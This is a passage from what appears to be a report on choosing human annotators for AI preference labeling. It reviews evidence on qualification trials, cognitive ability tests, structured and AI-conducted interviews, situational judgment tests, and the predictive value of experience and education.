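Here η is again the share of items the annotator judges carefully. The quantity c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), which measures how strongly a careful annotator (p) and the expert (q) lean toward the same answer.

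If the monitor knows c and sees only whether each label matched the expert's, the total number of matches contains all the information in the record about η. A cutoff on the proportion of matches is therefore a uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no other rule with the same rate of wrongly passing careless annotators will pass more of the careful ones. A monitor that also knew which pairs were clear could do better by giving those pairs more weight.

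Even the best rule can perform poorly if c is small. The table shows how many items a monitor would need to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the items, with a 10% chance of error in each direction.

| Pairs | Agreement, fully careful | Agreement, guessing on a fifth | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (c = 0.81) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 115 |
| Mixed (c = 0.5) | 75% | 70% | About 520 |
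| Close (c = 0.04) | 52% | 51.6% | About 100,000 |

Halving c roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

Differing preferences cause a worse problem, because c then varies between annotators and its value for each one is unknown. Suppose the retired pharmacist, who agrees with the researchers on 70% of items, judges every item carefully. All the pairs look clear to both sides, but on a quarter of them she and the researchers firmly prefer opposite answers. Her own c falls from 0.81 to about 0.41, which accounts for the 70% agreement without any guessing. A monitor that assumed a c of 0.81 would wrongly estimate that she was guessing on half of the items. Adding more items would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

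### The summarization study of 200 workers

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested a complete screen for people who judge computer-written summaries. The task is close to preference labeling, although the workers scored summaries instead of choosing between them. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

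In the qualification, workers first read definitions and examples of six qualities, including faithfulness to the article and coverage of its main points, and summarized the instructions in their own words. They then read three documents, each with one summary, and answered yes or no for each quality. The researchers scored these answers against their own ratings. The last document contained an attention check, an instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers.

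Despite their excellent approval records, 62 of the 200 failed the attention check. Only 26 passed the qualification, eight with no mistakes and 18 with one.

Those 26 could go on to an endurance task of about an hour, in which they rated how well 40 summaries captured the important information. Twelve finished, and seven of the other 14 didn't complete even the first of ten parts. This stage therefore selected people for persistence, though imperfectly, since one of the 12 submitted ratings in less time than most people would need to read the articles.

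The screen cost $514, or $42.80 per worker found. It cost this little because pay was low. The qualification paid $1 for about half an hour, and the endurance task paid $7.50 an hour. At $15 an hour throughout, the screen would have cost about $214 per worker.

The researchers then gave the 12 a new task, scoring how much information a summary shared with a reference summary. Eight finished all 30 parts within a week. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.534. Alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, but works for any number of people. Among 276 workers who had not gone through the screen, alpha was 0.080. Among eight workers from CloudResearch, a commercial service that vets crowd workers, it was 0.513.

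Selection may not account for all of the gap between 0.534 and 0.080. The screened workers had also received a lesson and an hour of practice. The unscreened workers completed only about two parts each, so they had little chance to get used to the task.

On a random sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers were useless or quite good. GPT-4's scores correlated 0.83 with the experts', so the experts' ratings weren't simply noise. The screened workers' scores correlated significantly with those of the CloudResearch workers, so the two groups probably shared some way of scoring that the experts didn't use.

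Zhang and colleagues concluded that their screen doesn't guarantee correct ratings and suggested adding a check for correctness to the endurance stage. The qualification stage had compared workers with experts, but only on yes-or-no questions about three summaries, while the later task used a five-point scale and a different criterion. A developer that wants expert-like judgments on hard comparisons should include hard comparisons in the trial, with answer keys that the experts have agreed on in advance.

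### A test that matches the task

Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, studied whether a qualification test must resemble the later work. They used an easy and a hard task, both with farm-camera images of cattle. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane, a sign of calving, was visible behind a cow. In the hard task, they chose among five labels, one for a cow mounting another and four for other images. Each task had its own test, and workers needed 8 out of 10 to pass the easy one and 5 out of 7 to pass the hard one. The researchers also recruited some workers without a test and others who held Amazon's Masters badge, which Amazon awards without publishing clear criteria.

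| Workers | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

The hard test selected better workers for both tasks, including the easy one, so matching the test to the task was probably not what mattered most. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests partly measured general diligence.

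The hard test may instead have selected better workers simply because fewer careless ones could pass it by guessing. A person clicking at random would pass the easy yes-or-no test about 5% of the time, but the hard five-label test only about 0.5% of the time. Preference trials usually offer two options, like the easy test, so they need more items to keep guessers out.

Each group that had passed a test or held the badge had only 16 to 26 people. The researchers found statistically significant differences, but they compared labels on more than 1,000 images per task, and one very good or very bad worker could affect hundreds of those labels. Each label also combined three workers' answers, so the table doesn't show how accurate individual workers were. The results give some reason to prefer a demanding trial, but they don't show that its content is unimportant, because both tests used cattle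 images and the group with the Masters badge, which had nothing to do with cattle, had the worst results on the hard task.

### Trial scores and later labels

Very few studies follow people from a trial into later work, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the correlation between trial scores and later preference labels, though the data must often exist. For the preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), every annotator first completed ten conversations in the same format as the real work. The team included attention tests, asked for written reasons, and over the whole project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The team could have compared the training records with the quality of later labels.

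Recent studies of other tasks provide less direct evidence. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) varied the error allowed on a size-adjustment screening task and examined how well models of pointing speed and accuracy then fitted participants' data. Pointing at targets requires care but little judgment. The Thai speech team compared entry tests in pilot studies and found that stricter ones improved data quality only marginally.

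An older study, *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), does report a correlation for individuals. Crowd workers took a qualification test and then looked for faults in computer programs. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.13 between their test scores and their number of correct answers. That would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.20 if both measures followed a bell curve. The test still distinguished accurate workers from inaccurate ones better than their professions did.

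A trial with good content can correlate only 0.20 with later work because it has too few items. If a trial with unlimited items would correlate 0.33 with later work, a 30-item version with a reliability of 0.37 would correlate only 0.20. Extending it to 100 items would raise the correlation to about 0.27. Selection researchers don't correct validity for measurement error in test scores, because an employer has to hire on the scores it has.

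## Cognitive ability tests for raters

A developer that finds a 100-item trial too expensive could buy a cognitive ability test instead. Publishers sell these tests ready-made, with known reliability, and an employer can score them without deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. In a typical test, applicants draw conclusions from short passages, continue number series and choose the shape that completes a pattern. People who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, quotes a definition of general cognitive ability that includes reasoning, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly.

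The abilities these tests measure could all help an annotator. Someone comparing two long answers about tax has to remember the first while reading the second, notice when a later paragraph contradicts an earlier one, and work out which guideline applies. Guidelines also change from project to project, so a person who learns new rules quickly should keep an advantage.

Psychologists think ability improves performance indirectly. The National Academies' *Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2017) summarizes a workshop on hiring forensic examiners, where the psychologist Dan Putka described a model in which performance depends directly on knowledge, skill and motivation. Ability increases knowledge and skill because able people learn more from the same training. Ability doesn't provide motivation, so an able annotator who finds the work dull may still skim the material.

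### Estimates from this century

The revised validity of 0.31 for ability tests comes from twentieth-century studies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled newer studies covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation with overall job performance was 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after correction. An earlier conference version, based on 113 studies, reported a corrected correlation of 0.23.

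If a test has a validity of 0.22, the higher scorer of two applicants will be the better performer about 57% of the time, compared with 60% for a validity of 0.31. Validity also varied between workplaces. The 80% credibility interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.36, so ability tests were almost useless in some settings and as good as a typical work sample in others.

The researchers suspect that the figure fell because jobs changed. Most of the old studies were in manufacturing, where supervisors mainly judged how much people produced and how well. More people now work in teams, and Sackett and colleagues explain that ratings of overall performance have come to include cooperation and conduct, which depend less on reasoning. This change could account for the whole decline. If ability correlates 0.31 with task performance, conduct is unrelated to either, and supervisors give task performance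 and conduct equal weight, ability will correlate 0.22 with the overall rating.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, find a decline in the validity of cognitive ability tests hard to reconcile with other research. Older studies found that these tests predict performance better in complex jobs, and manufacturing has given way to knowledge work, which is more complex, so their validity should have risen. Work may have become more complex while the definition of job performance broadened, but the broader definition would then have to lower validity by more than the added complexity raises it.

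Another objection came from Ones and Viswesvaran, who suspected that many of the newer studies were designed to show the value of a new test, which might make ability look weak. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* describes a preliminary check that compared studies in which a new test improved on ability alone, studies in which it didn't, and studies that didn't examine this. The validity of ability tests did not differ between the three groups. Sackett was an author of both the meta-analysis and the reply. Several of the critics have since co-written Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, which supports the continued use of these tests in hiring.

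### Ability and task performance

If teamwork and conduct explain the decline, ability tests should predict better for annotators than for most of today's employees, because an annotator usually works alone and an agreement rate does not measure helpfulness to colleagues. This inference from ordinary jobs holds only if ability predicts task performance better than it predicts supervisors' ratings, and if an agreement rate measures task performance.

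Cucina and Hayes provide good evidence on the first condition. They report a meta-analysis of reasoning tests that used three criteria, including performance in work simulations, which are simplified versions of job tasks. The table gives the average uncorrected correlations.

| Reasoning test | Supervisor ratings | Work simulations | Performance in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
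| Quantitative | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Nonverbal | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Based on formal logic | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

After correction for error in the criterion, verbal tests correlate 0.19 with supervisors' ratings and 0.42 with simulations, so error in the ratings explains little of the difference.

A more serious problem is that a simplified simulation is itself a kind of test, and some people are good at tests. Military studies help here because soldiers carried out real tasks, such as repairing a radio, while an observer marked each step. Cucina and Hayes used data that Hunter published in 1983 to calculate how well ability tests predicted performance. The average validity was 0.49 against hands-on tests and 0.27 against supervisor ratings, corrected for criterion error. In the US Army's Project A, ability tests had a validity of 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency and 0.15 for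 a measure based on ratings, both corrected for range restriction. The proficiency scores included written knowledge tests, so some of that gap may again come from similarity between tests.

Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests measure what people can do under observation rather than what they usually do. But in their reply they limit their conclusion to supervisor ratings of overall performance, and grant that ability probably predicts technical performance and success in training.

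The second condition is much more doubtful, because an agreement rate also reflects whether the annotator shares the researchers' taste. Suppose half of a project's items depend on facts and half on taste, and ability correlates 0.40 with accuracy on the factual half but has no relation to taste. If scores on the two halves vary equally and are uncorrelated, ability will correlate 0.28 with the overall agreement rate. If the developer measures that rate with only 50 gold items, at the reliability of 0.42 assumed earlier, the observed correlation will be about 0.18, barely above the 0.16 in the new meta-analysis.

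Mistakes in the answer key reduce the correlation further. If one annotator judges 90% of factual pairs correctly and another 60%, the gap between them is 30 points. If the key is wrong on a tenth of the pairs, they agree with it on 82% and 58%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, the 2023 commentary on traits and methods, treats the match between what a test measures and what the criterion measures as a key factor in selection. A developer can improve that match without changing the test by scoring factual and stylistic gold items separately. If an ability test predicts only the factual score, the developer can use it to select raters for factual work but not for stylistic work.

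### Laboratory tests of crowd workers' tasks

Researchers have also studied whether cognitive tests predict performance on crowd work. In *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues (2017) paid 24 people 40 euros each to come to a laboratory for up to two hours. The participants took eight standard tests, four visual and four verbal, and did eight kinds of crowd task, such as proofreading, identifying birds and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Average test scores correlated 0.89 with average accuracy on the tasks.

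That figure is far above the validity of any hiring method, and it would mislead an employer because it compares averages across all the tests and tasks, whereas an employer usually wants to fill one job. When Goncalves and colleagues used the test scores to predict accuracy on individual tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.76, but they had fitted that model to the same 24 people. When they predicted each person's results from the other 23, the correlation fell to 0.35. This lower figure is the relevant one for employers, who have to predict how new people will perform.

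None of the participants was a native English speaker, which may have raised all of the correlations. The verbal tests required them to unscramble words and rewrite sentences, and several tasks also depended on English. People with better English would have done well on both, even if their reasoning was no better. A developer worried about raters' English could test it directly.

### Five short tests on Mechanical Turk

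A 2019 experiment used shorter tests and real crowd workers. It became the basis for Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), *CrowdCog*, a system that assigns workers to tasks according to their cognitive skills. In the 2019 experiment, 102 Mechanical Turk workers took five tests that lasted about six minutes in total:

- naming the color of a word that might spell a different color
- giving the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows
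- switching between questions about letters and questions about numbers
- saying whether a letter matched the one shown three steps earlier
- clicking a set of boxes without repeating any

These tests measure control of attention, working memory and the ability to switch between rules. They are narrower than the reasoning tests that employers use, so their results can't simply substitute for evidence on general cognitive ability.

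The workers also did five tasks with known answers: judging the sentiment of sentences, counting infected blood cells, finding objects in paintings, proofreading, and transcribing old handwriting. Their average test scores and average task scores correlated at 0.47 (95% confidence interval about 0.30 to 0.61). On the sentiment task, the half of the workers with the higher predicted accuracy got 88% right, compared with 80% for the other half. Those predictions also used the workers' age, gender and education.

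Workers completed both the predictor and the criterion in one session of about 44 minutes, so a person who was tired, watching television or using a slow computer would probably do worse on both. The experiment did not test whether scores predict work a month later, which is what an employer needs to know.

A few inattentive people can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose that 97 careful workers average 85% on both the tests and the tasks, with a standard deviation of eight points, and that their two scores are unrelated. If five more people click at random and average 50% on both, with the same spread, the correlation across all 102 workers will be about 0.47.

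There is some evidence that inattention played a part. In the model that *CrowdCog* took from the 2019 experiment, the time workers spent on the instructions, which has more to do with diligence than ability, was one of the three best predictors for the sentiment task. Failed attention checks in the study of 200 workers also showed that inattention was common on the platform.

On the other hand, different tests predicted performance on different tasks, which general carelessness wouldn't explain. For instance, a test of switching between letters and numbers best predicted performance on transcription. That finding needed to be tested again with new workers, which *CrowdCog* did.

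### The CrowdCog assignment experiment

Hettiachchi and colleagues recruited 574 Mechanical Turk workers for an experiment with five conditions. The experiment used four of the earlier tasks and left out proofreading. In the baseline condition, workers chose their own tasks. In the assignment condition, they first took at least two cognitive tests, and the system gave them a task only if it predicted they would score above 50%. Another condition was limited to workers who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more.

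| Task | Baseline accuracy | Assigned by cognitive tests | Admitted by approval record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting cells | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Objects in paintings | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcription | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

Hettiachchi and colleagues summarize the improvement over the baseline as 5% to 20%. On individual tasks, it ranged from 0.8 to 24.6 percentage points.

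Transcription, the task with the most specific prediction, improved least, possibly because the switching test did not measure what it was supposed to. People normally slow down and make more mistakes when they switch between rules, but these workers showed no significant effect of that kind.

Assigning workers by cognitive tests did no better overall than the approval filter, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that both methods kept out people who weren't trying, though both may also have favored more able workers. The tests have the clear advantage that a developer can give them to new workers, who have no approval record. But they add to the cost, accounting for about $32 of the $48 total in the researchers' example.

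Only 63 of the 239 workers who started the assignment condition (26%) received a task. Most of the others left after two tests, before the system had enough results to consider them for every task. Those who stayed may already have been more patient. Hettiachchi and colleagues also ran the conditions one at a time instead of assigning workers to them at random. They counted some answers from a separate condition, in which workers had followed the system's recommendations, as assignment results. The large gains on three tasks are probably not due to chance, but the experiment can't show how much of them came from cognitive skill.

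A developer could test fairly cheaply whether ability or attention explains the correlation between test scores and labeling quality. It would give applicants the cognitive tests on one day and measure their labeling a few weeks later, with attention checks in both sessions. If the correlation remained after excluding everyone who failed a check, ability would be the better explanation. If it disappeared, the developer could drop the cognitive tests and keep the attention checks, which take a few seconds.

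### Forensic examiners

Fingerprint examiners do work somewhat like annotation. They compare two patterns closely, often for a long time, and decide whether both came from the same finger. The National Academies held their 2016 workshop because forensic laboratories wanted better ways to choose people for this kind of work.

The psychologists who spoke there treated ability tests as one option among several and wanted laboratories to start with a job analysis. Nancy Tippins, of the consulting firm CEB, said that an off-the-shelf test is fine for a common skill such as arithmetic, but an unusual skill may need a new test.

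Putka suggested judging examiners by their work on a sample of fingerprints. This criterion is much better than what most annotation projects have, because forensic researchers can collect prints from known fingers and be certain which pairs match, regardless of an examiner's taste. A developer could create a similar test by planting errors in chatbot answers, since it would then know for certain which answer was worse on that point.

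Forensic examiners also treat some mistakes as much worse than others. According to Heidi Eldridge, a researcher at RTI International who attended the workshop, the certification exam for fingerprint examiners allows some wrong answers on knowledge questions but none on identifying prints. Test designers usually avoid such rules because a single item is an unreliable measure. On an exam with 20 pairs of prints, an examiner who is 99% accurate would fail 18% of the time. A laboratory may accept these failures because a false match can send an innocent person to prison.

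An annotation project may be able to tolerate some errors but not others, such as approving a lethal drug dose. An ability score gives no direct information about which kind a person will make, but a test with planted errors does, and it can include the dangerous ones.

S. Morton McPhail, who represented the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, emphasized that evidence of validity supports only particular conclusions from a test's scores. A high score on a reasoning test might support the conclusion that someone will learn a 40-page guideline quickly, but not that they will recognize a warm tone.

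### Factual, technical, stylistic and value-laden labels

An ability test should help most with factual comparisons. Deciding whether a summary contradicts its source, or whether an argument follows from its premises, is close to answering a question on a verbal reasoning test. The work-simulation results also support this use. But a trial task made of such comparisons would measure much of the same ability. Work samples and ability tests correlate between 0.32 and 0.48. If that holds here, and the trial has a validity of 0.33 and the ability test 0.22, using both gives a validity only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the trial alone. With the older figure of 0.31 for ability tests, the gain is 0.04 to 0.06.

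The case for cognitive ability tests is stronger when applicants are beginners who will go through long training. They have no labeling skill to sample yet, and ability predicts success in training better than it predicts most other outcomes. Sackett and colleagues call it the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, although when they wrote, nobody had rechecked the training figures for the range restriction problem. Kulikowski adds that a small company can give an ability test right away, while a good structured interview takes time to write and trained people to conduct.

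Technical labels depend first on knowledge. Someone who has never studied pharmacology will miss a dangerous drug interaction however well they reason. A developer should therefore test knowledge of the subject, which also partly measures ability, since Cucina and Hayes put the average correlation between ability and job knowledge at 0.50. An ability test also predicts performance less well among specialists, because universities and employers have already selected them. If the test has a validity of 0.38 in the general population, and specialists' scores are only 70% as spread out, its validity among specialists will be about 0.28. An ability test may still be useful when specialists have to judge unfamiliar problems.

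For stylistic labels, cognitive ability probably matters while annotators are learning the rules and much less afterward. Applying a rule against exclamation marks, for example, takes little intelligence. If the rule is to prefer the friendlier answer, the developer needs annotators who share its sense of what sounds friendly, which number-series questions don't measure.

For value-laden labels, whether an ability test is useful depends on the purpose of the project. If the developer has written a detailed policy on political questions and wants annotators to apply it to new cases, more able people should do this more consistently. If the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, an ability test would do harm, since selecting high scorers would leave a sample that no longer resembles the public. This is partly because average scores differ between social groups.

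## Interviews, situational questions and credentials

Most employers use interviews to try to learn what an ability test can't show, such as why an applicant prefers one answer to another, or whether she really has the pharmacy degree on her résumé. Structured interviews work much better than unstructured ones, with a revised validity of 0.42 compared with 0.19.

### What makes an interview structured

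In an unstructured interview, the interviewer talks with each applicant about whatever comes up and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same questions, drawn from a job analysis. The interviewer scores each answer separately on a scale with anchors, which are written descriptions of what a poor, middling or excellent answer contains. The strictest version forbids improvised follow-up questions, while looser versions allow prompts from a prepared list.

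These rules remove several sources of error. Applicants' scores are hard to compare if some applicants got easier questions or help from an interviewer who liked them. Scoring answers one at a time also limits how much a good first answer raises the scores for later ones. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that professional recruiters who scored recorded interviews tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for the rest.

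Random error is probably only part of the explanation. If both kinds of interview measured the same qualities, a drop from 0.42 to 0.19 would mean that unstructured scores were only about a fifth as reliable as structured ones. That difference is very large, so the content of the questions probably matters too, since unplanned conversations easily drift toward hobbies and mutual acquaintances.

Structured interviews also vary widely in validity, with an 80% credibility interval from 0.18 to 0.66. The higher-scoring of two applicants would be the better performer 56% of the time at the bottom of that range and 73% of the time at the top. O'Shea and Luscombe, writing for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), urge researchers to find out what causes the variation.

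### Interviewing for a silent job

A spoken interview mostly samples speech and self-presentation, which annotators hardly use when they compare texts. Suppose half of the variance in interview scores reflects how well applicants judge answers, and the other half reflects fluency unrelated to labeling. If a pure measure of judgment had a validity of 0.42, the interview's validity would be 0.42 × √0.5, or about 0.30.

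An interview can reveal the reasons for a choice, though, which a multiple-choice trial can't. Someone who picks the correct answer because it is shorter will get the next pair wrong if the longer answer is better. The interviewer can sample this judgment by showing the applicant texts. The table gives two example questions with scoring anchors.

| | Checking a source | Applying a rule |
|---|---|---|
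| Material | A one-page article and two summaries. Summary A is polished and covers five points, but it says a company's profit rose 12% when the article says it fell 12%. Summary B is clumsy and covers three points, all correctly. | A project rule that answers must keep to any length the user sets, and a user's request for three sentences. Answer A has three dull sentences. Answer B has six excellent ones. |
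| Question | "Which summary is better, and how did you decide?" | "Which answer would you mark as better? What would you do if you thought the rule was wrong here?" |
| 5 points | Finds the reversed figure unaided, points to the line in the article and chooses B | Chooses A because of the rule and would report the disagreement, with a reason |
| 3 points | Chooses B, but finds the error only after the one permitted prompt: "Did you check the figures?" | Chooses A because of the rule, but would not tell anyone about the disagreement |
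| 1 point | Chooses A, or chooses B without ever finding the error | Chooses B because it is better written |

The question about the summaries would suit almost any project that cares about accuracy, but the question about length suits only projects in which annotators stand in for the developer. If the developer wants to know what users like, preferring the six excellent sentences is not a mistake.

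Two questions scored right or wrong have a reliability of only about 0.04, assuming the same spread among applicants as for trial tasks. Scoring answers against graded anchors gives more information per question, but the developer would still need many more questions. With that many, it could ask for written answers instead, which several people can score without hearing the applicant's voice.

### The experiment with 70,000 applications

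Suppliers such as Mercor have an AI system conduct interviews, though Fortune reports that Mercor staff then review them. The largest test of a similar arrangement is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

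Human and AI interviewers followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions suited to the applicant. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

| Share of applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
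| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The firm got more workers from the same number of applicants, but those workers did not stay longer. Among people who started the job, 82% were still there a month later in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed candidates who accepted an offer and started work were 6% more likely to stay, but in the experiment's figures, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

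Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. It covered an average of 6.78 topics, compared with 5.53 for human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because the applicant failed a requirement. Recruiters also gave higher scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. However, recruiters had conducted the human interviews they scored, but scored the AI interviews from recordings and transcripts, so they may have been more lenient toward people they had not spoken to.

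The experiment compares two kinds of interviewer, rather than applicants with high and low scores, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the AI interview's validity. Data on the quality of the hires' work are also limited. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in productivity. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months.

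Also, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical failures. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as chief AI economist at the recruitment firm. The biggest limitation for annotation is that the study covered customer service jobs. Customer service agents talk to strangers in English all day, so a phone interview is partly a work sample for them.

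### Evidence from micro1

The recruitment company micro1 is closer to annotation, since it uses an AI interviewer to hire people for AI training and other remote work. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with its system, and two of the researchers were affiliated with the company. In one, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. Shortlisted candidates then had a final interview with a hiring manager who didn't know which group they came from. Among those shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by recruiters who saw only résumés and résumé scores.

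The 95% confidence interval for that gap of about 17 points runs from roughly 1 to 34. In the other experiment, which added the AI interview to a live hiring process, the gap was 20 points, with an interval from −3 to 43. The outcome was another interview, so the experiments mainly show that one interview helps predict the result of the next. Aka and colleagues had no data on performance after hiring. About 75% of invited applicants never completed the AI interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes.

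Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied how well Zara, micro1's interviewer, was working. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 for problems such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, Zara's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, so applicants in March took a somewhat different test from applicants in August. Two reviewers who used the same detailed rubric on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, so written criteria don't guarantee equally strict scoring.

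*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that, in AI interviews in general, a fluent interviewer may ask irrelevant questions or reward a communication style that the job doesn't need, so a smooth conversation is not evidence that the score is meaningful. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) adds that a response can satisfy a scoring criterion without demonstrating ability at work. That paper's tests used computer-generated responses, and the same family of models produced most of the reference scores.

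There is some evidence that AI can score interviews well. Avery and colleagues had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded answers from applicants for technology jobs. The AI scores predicted the applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. But those outcomes depend partly on how well people present themselves to other employers, a skill that interviews test directly but labeling hardly requires. No one appears to have studied whether an AI interviewer's scores predict the quality of annotators' labels.

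### What one should do and what one would do

Meta's questions on sensitive topics resemble a situational judgment test, and the wording of such a test affects what it measures. Asking applicants what they *should* do tests whether they know the right response, while asking what they *would* do has them describe their own behavior.

An annotator might come across a distressing prompt about self-harm near the end of a shift. A "should" question about this situation might show two answers to the prompt and ask which one the annotator should prefer under the guidelines. A "would" question might read, "You are upset and have ten pairs left before the deadline. What would you do?" The options could include taking a break, skipping the pair, telling a manager and clicking through quickly.

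Applicants can easily lie about what they would do. A question about what they should do leaves less room for lying, because honest and dishonest applicants both gain by giving the best answer they know. The usual drawback of "should" questions is that people don't always do what they know is right. A nurse can know when to wash her hands and still skip it on a busy night. This matters less for annotators, because identifying the answer that the guidelines favor is most of their job. A "should" question about two chatbot answers is practically a trial item. "Would" questions are better suited to conduct around the labeling, such as how applicants deal with fatigue, but the employer has to trust the answers.

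If applicants read the policy first, a "should" question can also test whether they know what it says, regardless of whether they agree with it. An applicant who dislikes a rule on political questions can still correctly say what it requires.

"Should" tests have an average validity of 0.26, but writing several plausible responses for each situation takes experts a lot of time. A quicker-to-write format describes one response and asks how good it is. *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 samples with 3,685 people and found that these tests correlated 0.18 with job performance, or 0.20 after correction. The confidence interval for the uncorrected figure, 0.12 to 0.28, includes the average of 0.20 that the paper cites for the usual format, so the single-response format may be about as good. Most of the studies took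 place in laboratories with little at stake for participants, and results could differ among people who want a job. The format suits annotators who grade single answers, because the test task is nearly the same as their work.

### Examination markers with and without teaching experience

Applicants for annotation work often mention earlier labeling projects or a related career. In ordinary jobs, years of experience before hiring have a validity of only 0.07. British examination boards provide more relevant evidence because they have compared people from different backgrounds on the same judging task.

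In *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Scoring of Extended English Questions?* (2009), Royal-Dawson and Baird gave 57 markers the normal training and had them all mark the same 98 students' work. The markers were graduates, trainee teachers, teachers and experienced markers. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most of the questions. Markers without it were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare reading and writing tasks, so Royal-Dawson and Baird proposed choosing markers by question type.

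The study averaged only 14 people per group, so it could easily have missed modest differences. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, by Meadows and Billington, had 359 participants: 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. The participants marked parts of scripts from GCSE English, an exam pupils usually take at 16. The four groups were equally accurate overall, but the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. An employer that needs every mark to be dependable might still prefer the examiners.

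A 2007 study by Meadows and Billington found no justification for considering examiners' backgrounds when recruiting them, according to *Research into marking quality* (2009), a report by England's curriculum authority, QCA. QCA nevertheless gave priority to qualified teachers with experience of the age group, and said it would review the practice later.

Unlike most annotators, exam markers have a mark scheme that spells out what earns credit, which supplies some of the knowledge a teacher would otherwise bring. According to *Research Matters* (2007), a Cambridge Assessment publication, increasing the marker's expertise or making the task less demanding can make marking more accurate. An AI developer has the same choice. It can hire a pharmacist to judge an answer about a common drug, or attach the relevant page of a drug reference and hire a careful reader. The page won't help much if the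 answer involves a patient with four illnesses and nine prescriptions.

### Education and the Baichuan comparison

General education seems to be a weak predictor of labeling quality. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers' coding of political texts with reference labels. Workers with a degree or more political knowledge initially appeared to do better, but neither trait reliably separated good coders from poor ones. The sample was modest, so a small benefit is still possible. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that education and other personal traits did not usefully predict how inconsistent an annotator would be in two datasets of people's judgments about AI.

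Developers may struggle to detect any effect of education in their own teams. Chalkidis notes that about 90% of the InstructGPT annotators had an undergraduate or master's degree. At that rate, a team of 40 would have only about four people without a degree to compare with the rest.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups at the Chinese company Baichuan AI. One group was highly educated internal annotators who had been through several rounds of specialized training, and the other was people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could rate the two answers in a pair as equal.

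The groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and chose opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other didn't. About 85% of the disagreements were over whether there was a difference worth recording.

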